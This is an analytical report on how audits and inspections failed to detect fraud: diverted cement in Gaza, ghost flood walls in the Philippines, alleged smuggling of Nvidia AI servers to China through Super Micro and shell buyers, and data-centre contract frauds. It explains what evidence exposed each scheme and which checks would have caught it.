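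The two complaints are connected, because scarcity makes diversion more profitable. Someone who bought a ton at 540 shekels and sold it at 3,000 made 2,460 shekels, compared with 1,620 if they had sold it at four times the purchase price, the highest markup The Guardian reported in 2014. NPR also reports that many contractors and vendors responded to the requirements by dealing outside the mechanism. Stricter checks on registered warehouses gave traders more reason to deal elsewhere, so the records could become more accurate while covering less of the market.

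A better test would have compared the cement allotted to a household with the amount used in its repair. If a household has a coupon for ten tonnes and a surveyor finds that the repair took four, the other six need explaining. The engineers in Java made a similar comparison when they dug up village roads. Checking 100,000 homes this way would be expensive, but a random sample would have given both sides an estimate of the leakage, which neither had.

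### Flood walls that existed only on paper

In the Philippines, some public works were missing altogether. In August 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. visited a riverbank in Baliuag, north of Manila, and found no flood wall, although the public works department had recorded one there as complete and paid about 55 million pesos (roughly $1 million) for it. The completion record and the payment file matched, but both depended on officials of the same department.

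The Commission on Audit, the country's state auditor, compared the locations in approved plans with what its teams found on site. At some sites, officials showed the auditors a wall in a different place, and satellite images indicated that it had been there before the contract began. An ordinary photograph of that wall would have supported the false claim. A photograph is useful as evidence only if it establishes where and when it was taken, and if an older image of the same spot shows that the structure is new.

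In October 2025 the Philippine public works secretary, Vince Dizon, reported 421 suspected "ghost" projects among about 8,000 that inspectors had checked. At that rate, an auditor who visited 56 projects at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one ghost. The Ombudsman, who prosecutes corruption cases, filed the first charges in the country's anti-corruption court that November, alleging substandard work on a 289-million-peso dike in the province of Oriental Mindoro. It takes an engineer to detect that a wall is too thin or made of poor materials. Anyone with the right coordinates could have found that the wall in Baliuag was missing, but the government paid for it before anyone independent had checked the site.

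### Fixed concrete and movable servers

Because concrete stays where the builder pours it, an owner who becomes suspicious five years later can still drill into the slab and measure its thickness and strength, which often makes up for a missed inspection. This applies to the buildings that house AI servers. But some facts cannot be determined once the concrete has hardened. In the Boston case, no one could tell from the tunnels when the plant had mixed each load. Someone other than the supplier has to record such facts at the time, on equipment the supplier does not control.

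Servers are easier to trace than cement because each has a serial number, and some newer chips also support attestation. When a household in Gaza resold a sack of cement, nobody could trace it back to a coupon. If police seize a diverted server, its serial number may lead them to the first buyer, provided nobody has altered it. But servers can be moved overnight, so an inspector who finds 2,000 of them in a hall knows only that they were there that day. By contrast, the absence of a flood wall at its recorded coordinates is strong evidence that nobody built it there.

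A data centre therefore needs repeated checks, even if the first is thorough. A construction auditor can measure most of the materials at the end of the job, but a server auditor who waits may find the machines gone. Visits at short notice help, but the Boston plant shows how easily staff can hide a practice during an inspection, so inspectors also need evidence from the days between visits.

The operator's own inventory software is poor evidence for those days, for the same reason as Boston's batch tickets. An operator that controls the computer producing the log can make a convincing record of servers being present after they have been removed. Attestation is stronger evidence because it depends on a key inside the chip, not on what an employee types. It still shows only that the chip exists and is switched on, so the inspector needs a separate way to establish where it is.

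Electricity use can provide another independent record, because the utility, rather than the operator, measures it. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts under heavy load, so 2,000 such servers would need about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the hall draws only 2 megawatts, most of the servers are idle, missing or fake. An inspector cannot tell which from the meter reading, but the shortfall is a reason to visit.

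Investigators should also look for records that a dishonest company needs for its own use. Aggregate's dispatchers had to track leftover concrete, and a reseller that diverts servers must track who has paid and where to send the machines. Its private messages and ledgers may be more accurate than anything it shows an inspector. But Massachusetts police needed a whistleblower and search warrants to get Aggregate's logs. An auditor visiting a data hall in Malaysia has no power to search the reseller's office, so access to such records will usually depend on an insider or the local police.

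## Prosecuted diversions of AI servers

Investigators in Boston learned the truth about the concrete from a log that the supplier kept for its own use. US prosecutors say they have comparable evidence in the largest server case: encrypted messages among the people who arranged the sales, and footage of two men putting labels on fake servers. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but another denies the charges and has yet to stand trial.

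### Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro, which is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

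The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Under the alleged scheme, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to buyers in China.

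Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that headlines often misreport as the amount smuggled. The department gives a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China.

That burst of orders should have stood out, because $510 million in three weeks is $170 million a week. In the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 ranked eleventh among its customers and brought in about $99.7 million, or less than $8 million a week, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. But honest customers were probably in a hurry too, because new US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May. Fortune (2026) quotes a text message in which Liaw allegedly told a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before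 May 13!" Super Micro could have seen from its sales figures that the customer was rushing, but only the message links the rush to the people now accused.

The company's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang then got the holds lifted. CRN quotes the allegation that the defendants used encrypted apps to draft false answers to the compliance team's questions and pressed some of its members to approve shipments.

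If this is true, the control detected the problem but failed because a senior salesman could overrule it. The remedy would be a compliance officer whom no one in sales can overrule. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to both its chief executive and its board. Reporting to the board might not have been enough at Super Micro, because Liaw was a board member.

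Company-1 also had to explain where it was putting so many servers, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to show that it had enough data-centre space. Servers with Nvidia's recent chips cost roughly $280,000 to $540,000 each in the other cases described below, so $2.5 billion would buy about 4,600 to 8,900. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would need 46 to 89 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings in the region can supply that much power, and a landlord or utility could have told Super Micro whether Company-1 was a customer.

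An earlier internal review also missed the alleged scheme, which was already under way according to the prosecutors' dates. Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A special committee of one board member investigated the auditor's concerns and found no evidence of fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). The committee reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company knew of a diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

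The committee's sample of 11 transactions was small. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from Company-1, the alleged front company. If one in 20 export transactions had also been with Company-1, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including none of them. Even if the committee had picked one, the file would have contained a purchase order, an end-use statement and perhaps a lease that all agreed with each other.

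### What the inspectors saw

In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of dummy servers where Company-1 said it kept its purchases. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access.

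EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. The Justice Department gives no exact number in its announcement, but 2,107 is consistent with its "thousands" of dummies. The figure fits less well with an FBI official's remark, in the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that the men had diverted "hundreds of servers". At $280,000 to $540,000 each, the $510 million of servers from spring 2025 alone would number about 940 to 1,800, so "hundreds" is probably too low.

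The warehouse count, whatever the exact number, was only one side of a material balance. At the same prices, 2,107 servers would have cost between $590 million and $1.1 billion, less than half the value of the servers Company-1 bought over the two years. Company-1 may have bought some of the others after August or stored them elsewhere. To be reassured by a full warehouse, an auditor would also have needed to know how many servers Company-1 had received by that day and where it claimed to keep the rest.

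If every server in the warehouse was a labelled dummy, an auditor could have exposed the fraud by picking any one and switching it on, whereas counting more of them would not have helped. Keeping the servers in storage was also suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that has paid for thousands needs a good reason to leave them in boxes.

The Commerce Department sent its own inspectors in December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some of the August dummies were used again. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer while posing as a law firm assistant.

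If Super Micro's auditors had put their own numbered seals on the machines in August, the Commerce inspectors could have checked those seals in December. Removing a seal would have left a trace, but a sticker that comes off with warm air can be moved to any box. Even without seals, a close comparison of the photographs might have shown the same scratches under different serial numbers, because the two inspections involved some of the same objects.

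The December inspection should not be counted as a failure, though, because the Justice Department writes only of "an attempt to pass" it and does not say whether the officer was fooled. It also does not say who owned the cameras, when investigators obtained the footage, or how the case began. The inspection may have aroused suspicion, or the government may already have had a source and arranged the visit to see what Company-1 would do. The second explanation is plausible because the indictment followed within three months, which is quick for a case of this size, but this is a guess.

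### One plea, one denial

Sun pleaded guilty on Thursday 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The original indictment had only the first three. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be the date of a later filing. Sun must have pleaded earlier, because MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* described the unsealed court papers on 9 October. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

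Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The court originally planned to try him in November. In June his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents in a criminal investigation, and argued that the company's reply might help the defence. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the judge moved the trial to March 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* still gave the old date of 2 November after Sun's plea. EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, but did not specify whether this is the trial. Chang has not appeared in court.

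Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed broadly as described, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. A jury will have to consider that a cooperating witness hopes for a shorter sentence.

Super Micro's independent directors finished a second inquiry in August 2026, with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. They found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. The finding on sales does not contradict the prosecutors' account, in which Super Micro sold to Company-1, which nobody has described as a banned customer, and the offence lay in what happened after that. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

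Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given the inquiry only limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

### Buyers without a business

Company-1 looked like a large customer, but in two other cases the buyer was a small American firm with no apparent use for AI chips.

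US authorities call the first investigation Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which he bought or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the local US Attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, who describes Hsu's company, Hao Global, as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". Hao Global paid with more than $50 million in wire transfers traced to China, some from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

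Hsu bought thousands of the chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China. A sale from one American address to another needs no export licence, so a seller might not apply its export checks. But an ordinary credit check would have led the seller to ask how a firm with no assets could pay for $160 million of chips, and the bank transfers showed where the money came from.

The shipping papers described the goods as adapters and ordinary computer equipment. Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand name, SANDKYAN. A customs officer comparing the label with the declaration would have found no mismatch. She would have needed to recognise the chip itself or notice that the insured value, if it reflected the real contents, was too high for adapters.

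Authorities seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and say they stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Two other men face related charges. The complaints against them allege a conspiracy going back to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's purchases began. The public accounts do not explain what first drew investigators' attention.

In the second case, prosecutors in Tampa charged four people in November 2025 with sending Nvidia hardware to China. The buyer of record was Janford Realtor, a property company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. The allegations cover ten HP supercomputers and hundreds of chips, including at least 50 H200s (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The group allegedly used false contracts and shipping documents, and Fortune (2026) mentions a route through Thailand.

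The payments were again the weak point. Sellers allegedly received wire transfers that originated in China for goods ordered by a Florida estate agent. A seller's accounts department would almost certainly notice this, but a seller involved in the scheme would have no reason to report it, and prosecutors have charged one of the sellers, an Alabama man whose company received $2 million from Janford. The bank could also see the transfers, but it would not necessarily have known what they paid for.

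President Trump's decision to allow some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to approved customers in China has complicated a chip-smuggling prosecution in Houston, where defendants sought records of how the White House reached that policy. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the government to hand over a range of internal documents, then withdrew the demand in June 2026 in an order that also delayed the trial. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, suggests calling a Commerce licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

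That dispute was about which documents the defence could see, and the judge did not exclude any evidence in settling it. EconoTimes writes that key evidence was excluded in one of the five US prosecutions it reviewed, but does not identify the case or give the court's reasons.

### Accurate papers as far as Malaysia

Earthmade Computer, a California company, allegedly sold more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to buyers in China, including the Chinese government. The paperwork listed customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time, and freight forwarders then sent the servers to China. Police arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026.

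The indictment describes an order by Earthmade for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A packing list records only their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

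The packing list may well have been accurate, since the servers did go to Kuala Lumpur. The email is more notable, because it told someone in the Malaysian government the true destination while American export records still showed Malaysia. The newspaper does not report why the co-conspirator wrote it, what the official did with it or when US investigators obtained it. If the two governments had routinely compared American exports of AI servers to Malaysia with the servers leaving Malaysia, they might have found the discrepancy without the email.

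The payments were also a warning sign. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipment companies based in Malaysia, and Hao Global was partly funded by a logistics company. Freight companies normally move other people's servers and have little reason to buy them. A seller that finds a freight firm paying for the goods should ask whose money it is, even if the firm is in a permitted country.

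Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the charges came about two years after the last one. Lui is charged with smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money, and none of the charges has gone to trial.

Taiwanese prosecutors acted faster. In August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the accused include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, and that they allegedly helped forge documents. As with Liaw and Chang, people at the companies responsible for checking the customer allegedly helped the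 customer get past the checks. The published accounts do not say how prosecutors identified the accused.

Prosecutors in Singapore treated a similar sale as a fraud on the seller. In February 2025, they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip. He said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which had then gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether that was their final destination.

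The Singapore case shows that end-use statements can help prosecutors even though they rarely reveal a diversion. They rarely do so because a dishonest buyer will sign a false one. Singapore does not enforce American export law, but its prosecutors could charge a false statement to a supplier as an offence under Singaporean law. This let them bring the case without first proving where the servers ended up.

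In October 2025, The New York Times reported that US officials were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia hardware on a very large scale. Nobody had proved a diversion at that point. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating. Megaspeed said it followed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign of diverted chips. In November 2026, Mint was still referring to an investigation.

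An inventory would compare the serial numbers Nvidia's partners had shipped with those of the machines running in Megaspeed's data halls. A match would show that the hardware was where it should be, but not who was renting it. A customer check would establish who owned Megaspeed and who its tenants were, but it could find nothing wrong even if some of the servers had been moved elsewhere. Nvidia's assurance is stronger evidence than a customer's own, but a published count by an independent auditor would be better.

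### Which checks failed, and what exposed the schemes

The table lists the controls that each scheme had to get past. The third column describes allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Control in place | How it failed | What exposed the scheme, or supports the charges | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: sales | Holds on shipments, questions to the customer, proof of data-centre space | Managers had the holds lifted; false answers and leases | Origin of the case not public; encrypted messages | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
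| Super Micro: inspections | Company audit, August 2025; Commerce inspection, December 2025 | Dummy servers fooled the audit; outcome of the Commerce inspection not public | Cameras filmed the preparations | As above |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Seller's check of the buyer; export declarations | Shell company as buyer; chips relabelled and misdescribed | Origin not public; wire transfers from China, seized chips | Hsu pleaded guilty; two others charged |
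| Janford Realtor | Seller's check of the buyer; shipping documents | Property firm as buyer; false papers; a seller took part | Origin not public; wire transfers from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Earthmade | End-user documents for the manufacturers | False end users; servers shipped onward | Origin not public; emails, bank records | Lui charged, October 2026 |
| Keelung | Documents stating where the servers would go | Forged documents, with help from company staff | Origin not public | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
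| Singapore | Buyer's statement to the suppliers | False statement about the end user | Anonymous tip | Three people charged, February 2025 |

Document checks failed in every case, as expected, since a scheme that cannot produce the right documents never gets any servers. As in Boston, most of the evidence against the defendants comes from records made for other purposes, in these cases messages, wire transfers and camera footage.

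The Singapore case, which began with a tip, is the only one whose starting point is publicly known. One case is far too little evidence to rank the ways of discovering a diversion. Bank records appear in three of the cases, but investigators can usually demand them once they have a suspect, so their presence in an indictment is weak evidence that payments revealed the scheme. It is better evidence that payments would have revealed the scheme if someone had looked earlier. A bank that knew Hao Global was buying AI chips, or a seller that knew where Hao Global's money came from, would have had good reason to stop the sale. As far as the public record shows, nobody connected the two facts in time.

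The table lists customs mainly as a control that accepted false declarations. Customs may have played a larger part in Operation Gatekeeper, since Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the US immigration and customs agency, worked on the case with the FBI and the Commerce Department. The Justice Department has not said whether a customs officer opened a suspicious box or agents already knew which boxes to open.

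As another safeguard, Nvidia refuses to service or repair diverted servers, and its spokesman John Rizzo argues that building a data centre from smuggled parts is extremely difficult. Refusing repairs must lower the value of a smuggled server somewhat, but if the allegations are right, buyers in China still paid hundreds of millions of dollars for servers without support.

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries would have forced Earthmade to apply for a licence before shipping to a Malaysian customer, which would have let BIS examine that customer. The requirement would have made little difference to chips declared as adapters, because exporters who misdeclare their goods do not apply for a licence. Hao Global and Janford might have qualified for its exemption because they were American companies on paper.

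### Only detected schemes reach court

When Operation Gatekeeper became public, the AI policy analyst Lennart Heim asked in The Wire China how many more schemes like it there were. Court cases cannot show the total, because undetected schemes are never prosecuted.

Undetected schemes also distort the picture of how smugglers work. Suppose ten groups relabel their boxes and investigators catch half of them, while a hundred groups use a real company with a real data centre and investigators catch 2%. The courts would see five relabelling cases and two of the other kind. Anyone reading the files would conclude that relabelling was the main problem, though it accounted for only one scheme in eleven. An agency that trained its inspectors on those files would mostly get better at detecting relabelling, which it already catches more often.

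US cases are also easier to bring when a suspect can be arrested in the United States. Hsu lived in Texas, Lui worked in California, and agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Chang, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large, and the March indictment did not charge Company-1's executives, who allegedly placed the orders and received the servers. An equally large scheme might never reach a US court if it shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a reseller in Malaysia, paid through Asian banks and employed nobody in America.

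If the two-year gap between shipment and charge in the Earthmade case is typical, most diversions in 2026 will not become public until 2028. The current cases mainly involve methods used from 2023 to 2025, when exports to Malaysia and Singapore often needed no licence, and smugglers may have changed their routes since then.

The bias also makes the controls look less effective than they are. When a seller refuses an order from a property company with money from China, the seller loses a sale and perhaps puts a note in a file, and the buyer goes elsewhere or gives up. Such refusals may be common, but they don't lead to indictments, so case records contain nearly all the known failures of customer checks and almost none of their successes. The table therefore doesn't show that these checks never work.

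One well-documented case can show how a control can fail. If the Super Micro allegations hold up, they show that a count of labelled boxes does not prove that servers are present. To find out how often such counts are wrong, BIS would have to inspect buyers chosen at random, including those nobody suspects, and publish how many failed.

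## Data-centre money: grants, contracts and loans

The owner of a data-centre building project pays in stages and can withhold the next payment until someone has checked the latest work. BIS, by contrast, has little control over a server once the buyer has it. Most controls on a data-centre budget rely on the owner's power to withhold payment, and they fail when the person who checks the work or approves the payment takes a share of the diverted money.

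### From tender to final payment

The owner first invites several firms to submit sealed bids. Competition should prevent an inflated price, since a builder who adds 10% to fund a bribe risks losing to one who doesn't. Bidders can undermine this competition by agreeing in advance who will win, and an employee of the owner can do so by inviting only one genuine bidder or by telling a favourite what its rivals have offered. The file may still contain several bids and a plausible winner, so an auditor should phone the losing firms and ask whether they really bid.

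Monthly payments for certified progress should stop the builder from collecting for work it has not done, unless the site manager accepts false percentages. The builder can also exploit these payments without an accomplice, because it usually proposes the price of each item. Suppose the foundations cost $20 million and the cooling plant $30 million, but the builder swaps the two prices, which leaves the total unchanged. Once the foundations are finished, the builder can truthfully claim $30 million, and it then holds $10 million of the owner's money for a cooling plant it has not started. The owner therefore needs its own estimate for each item before it signs the contract.

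An independent engineer who signs each claim before the lender releases money should catch missing quantities, weak materials and exaggerated progress, unless the engineer is careless or colludes with the builder. The lender should choose and pay the engineer itself, then recover the cost from the borrower, to avoid the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

The owner also withholds part of each payment, often 5% or 10%, until the building works and the builder has repaired any defects. This protects the owner against a builder that leaves the job unfinished or does it badly. An insider can defeat the control by releasing the money early. The protection is also limited to the sum withheld, so a builder who has overcharged by more than that can abandon the job and still come out ahead.

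A main contractor can divert money even when the owner has paid the correct amount. If it is short of cash on another job, it may spend the money there and leave the electricians unpaid. Owners of American projects therefore commonly ask each subcontractor to sign a waiver giving up its right to claim against the property for the sum it has received. An unpaid electrician will usually refuse to sign. The waivers prove nothing, however, if the subcontractor is a shell company that the contractor controls, or if a real subcontractor signs for more than it received and shares the difference with the contractor. To detect a shell company, the owner has to find out who owns the subcontractor and whether it has any workers. Bank confirmations would show whether a real subcontractor received less than it signed for.

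If a lender takes servers as security for a loan, it records its claim in a public register. A second lender who searches the register should find that claim. But American registers list claims by the borrower's name, and an entry can describe the equipment in general terms. A borrower could therefore move the servers to a sister company and pledge them again under that company's name. A warehouse or data-centre manager could help the borrower by certifying to both lenders that the machines are there and free of other claims. Lenders would be safer if every entry included serial numbers that they could search.

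### Billed, delivered and powered

Suppose a contractor bills the owner for 500 racks full of servers at $1 million each. The site has received 460 of them, 40 fewer than billed, and only 430 have power, 30 fewer than received. These two gaps come from different records and have different innocent explanations, so an investigator should not start by looking for 70 stolen racks.

| Gap | Records that expose it | Innocent explanations to exclude | Next check |
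|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billed but not delivered | Payment claim, compared with the carrier's delivery data and the site's receiving log | The contract allows billing on order or for goods in storage; racks are in transit or at another building; the bill and the count have different dates | Payment terms, a visit to any warehouse, the manufacturer's list of serial numbers |
| 30 delivered but not powered | Receiving log, compared with start-up test records and power readings for each rack | The grid connection or cooling is late; racks failed their tests; some are spares or under repair | Find all 30, compare their serial numbers, open them and switch them on |

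The three-way match should stop payment for the first 40, unless someone at the loading dock signed for 500. The manufacturer's list then helps distinguish two kinds of fraud. If the manufacturer shipped 500 racks to the contractor, someone has the missing 40 and the owner should search for them. If it shipped only 460, the contractor billed for racks it never bought, and the owner should trace the payments.

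A dishonest contractor is most likely to explain missing racks by saying they are in storage. The owner should count the racks on site and in the warehouse on the same day, compare serial numbers, and ask the warehouse operator whether anyone else claims the same racks.

Construction delays can easily explain why 30 racks have no power, since racks often arrive before the transformers that will supply them. But it is also easy to remove chips from racks that have stood in a corner for months. The utility bill would not reliably show whether 430 or 460 racks were running. If each rack draws 100 kilowatts under heavy load, the difference is between 43 and 46 megawatts, and ordinary changes in workload could account for that 7% gap. The investigator therefore needs a reading from each rack.

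If all 40 missing racks turned out to be fraudulent, retaining 5% of the price would not cover the loss. The owner would have paid $475 million for $460 million of equipment, leaving it $15 million short even if it kept the whole retained sum. If it had retained 10%, it would have paid $450 million and could withhold enough to cover the missing racks.

### Padded costs at PEZY Computing

Counting racks would not have exposed the fraud at PEZY Computing, a Japanese company, because the supercomputer it helped develop was real. That machine, Gyoukou, ranked as the world's fourth-fastest in November 2017. The next month, Tokyo prosecutors arrested PEZY's president, Motoaki Saito, and another official, Daisuke Suzuki, on suspicion of obtaining ¥431 million ($3.8 million) from NEDO, a state-backed technology agency, by padding the company's development expenses (The Japan Times, 2017).

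In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Suzuki to three years in prison, suspended for four years. By then the case covered about ¥653 million ($5.8 million) in subsidies, according to Kyodo (2018). The court concluded that Suzuki had colluded with Saito, who was still on trial.

The check on claimed expenses failed. An agency that subsidises development costs has to know what the work cost, and it can learn little about that from a successful machine. The Japan Times (2018) reported that prosecutors and tax authorities also suspected PEZY of inflating the cost of work outsourced to affiliated companies to reduce its taxable income. The same method could defeat a subsidy audit, because an affiliate can issue an invoice for any amount and the payment will match it. An auditor would have to look at the affiliate's own wages and purchases.

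If a funder paid a fixed sum for a computer of a given speed, the developer would gain nothing by exaggerating its costs. But the funder would need a good estimate of the right price beforehand, which is difficult to make for a machine nobody has built.

### The certifier in the Jain case

Deepak Jain's company, AiNET, operated a data centre in Beltsville, Maryland. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, paid AiNET about $10.7 million to use the data centre from 2012 to 2018. The contract required the site to have a high reliability rating, and AiNET supplied letters certifying it as Tier IV, the highest level.

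The Justice Department's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements* describes Jain's 2024 indictment on six counts of major fraud and one of making false statements. Prosecutors alleged that he had created the certifier, Uptime Council, and drafted its letters himself. Five years after the first certification, Jain had an employee send the SEC an updated letter from Uptime Council, according to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026). The defence maintained that the company had fully performed the contract.

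The SEC had reasons for doubt long before the indictment. It had problems with security, cooling and power, which the rating was supposed to cover. According to Data Center Dynamics, court papers also allege that the company kept SEC staff from seeing infrastructure that might have made them suspicious. Either the faults or the alleged refusal of access should have prompted the SEC to ask the certifier who had inspected the site and when. A second letter from the same source added no independent evidence.

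Neither case against Jain reached a verdict. In January 2026 prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a criminal case while the defendant meets agreed conditions. It required Jain to pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and to do 150 hours of community service. In August, Jain and AiNET agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a civil claim. In that claim, the government alleged that the site did not even meet Tier III, Peoples Gazette (2026) reported. NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims* also reports an allegation that Uptime Council was not an operating company and never inspected the data centre.

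If none of these payments counts towards another, they total $3.3 million, less than a third of what the SEC paid under the contract. But the SEC received a working service for six years, so the contract price overstates its loss.

### Amazon's property managers

Amazon's dispute over data centres in Northern Virginia shows how much a tender depends on the employees who run it. The fullest account is by an appeal judge, Rushing (2025), in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. WDC Holdings LLC*. The court had to read disputed facts in Amazon's favour at that stage, so the account describes what Amazon might have proved at trial.

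Amazon managers Carleton Nelson and Casey Kirschner chose sites and developers, negotiated terms and steered deals through internal approval. In September 2017 Northstar, a developer run by Brian Watson, submitted its first bid for a lease and won. Nelson and Kirschner told Amazon that Northstar had beaten competitors, but the parties disputed whether any other developer had received the invitation to bid. Northstar went on to work on nine leases, for which Amazon authorised about $415.5 million in payments, according to Data Center Knowledge.

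Northstar sent over $5 million in "referral fees" to a trust whose only trustee was Kirschner's brother. The trust passed part of the money to the two managers through a network of other entities. Amazon alleged that its rent had funded these payments, since the rent was a percentage, called the yield, of the project's cost, which included the developer's fees.

Suppose a building costs $40 million and the yield is 7%, so the rent is $2.8 million a year. If the developer adds a $1 million fee and the manager accepts a yield of 7.5%, the rent rises to $3.075 million, almost 10% more. Amazon alleged that the defendants used both methods. Northstar's emails suggest that it would have accepted a lower yield on one lease, but it agreed a higher one with Kirschner, just below the yield a rival had proposed. A reviewer comparing the two offers would have concluded that Amazon had chosen the cheaper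 one.

Amazon also bought land in two deals that allegedly involved kickbacks. In one, two Northstar employees bought a property and sold it to Amazon the same day for over $15.5 million more than they had paid. Someone at Amazon outside the property team could have caught this by asking when the seller had bought the property and for how much. Amazon's leases contained an anti-bribery clause, but it relied on the landlord to report any improper payment, and Watson had signed the leases for the landlords.

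A whistleblower alerted Amazon, which began investigating and informed federal law enforcement. By then, Nelson, Kirschner and Kirschner's brother had allegedly received at least $7 million.

Prosecutors dropped the criminal case. Kirschner's brother and a Northstar employee had pleaded guilty in March 2023 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but in January 2024 prosecutors asked the court to throw out both pleas, saying that the prosecutions were not in the interests of justice (Rosenblatt, 2024, *DOJ drops charges against 2 accused of bilking Amazon*). They had declined to charge other alleged conspirators and described the two men's involvement as comparatively minimal (Bloomberg Law, 2024, *Prosecutors Move to Toss Criminal Fraud Charges in Amazon Case*). Nelson, Kirschner and Watson denied wrongdoing. Nelson's lawyers argued that his employment contract gave him leeway to do business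 with Amazon's clients, GeekWire reported.

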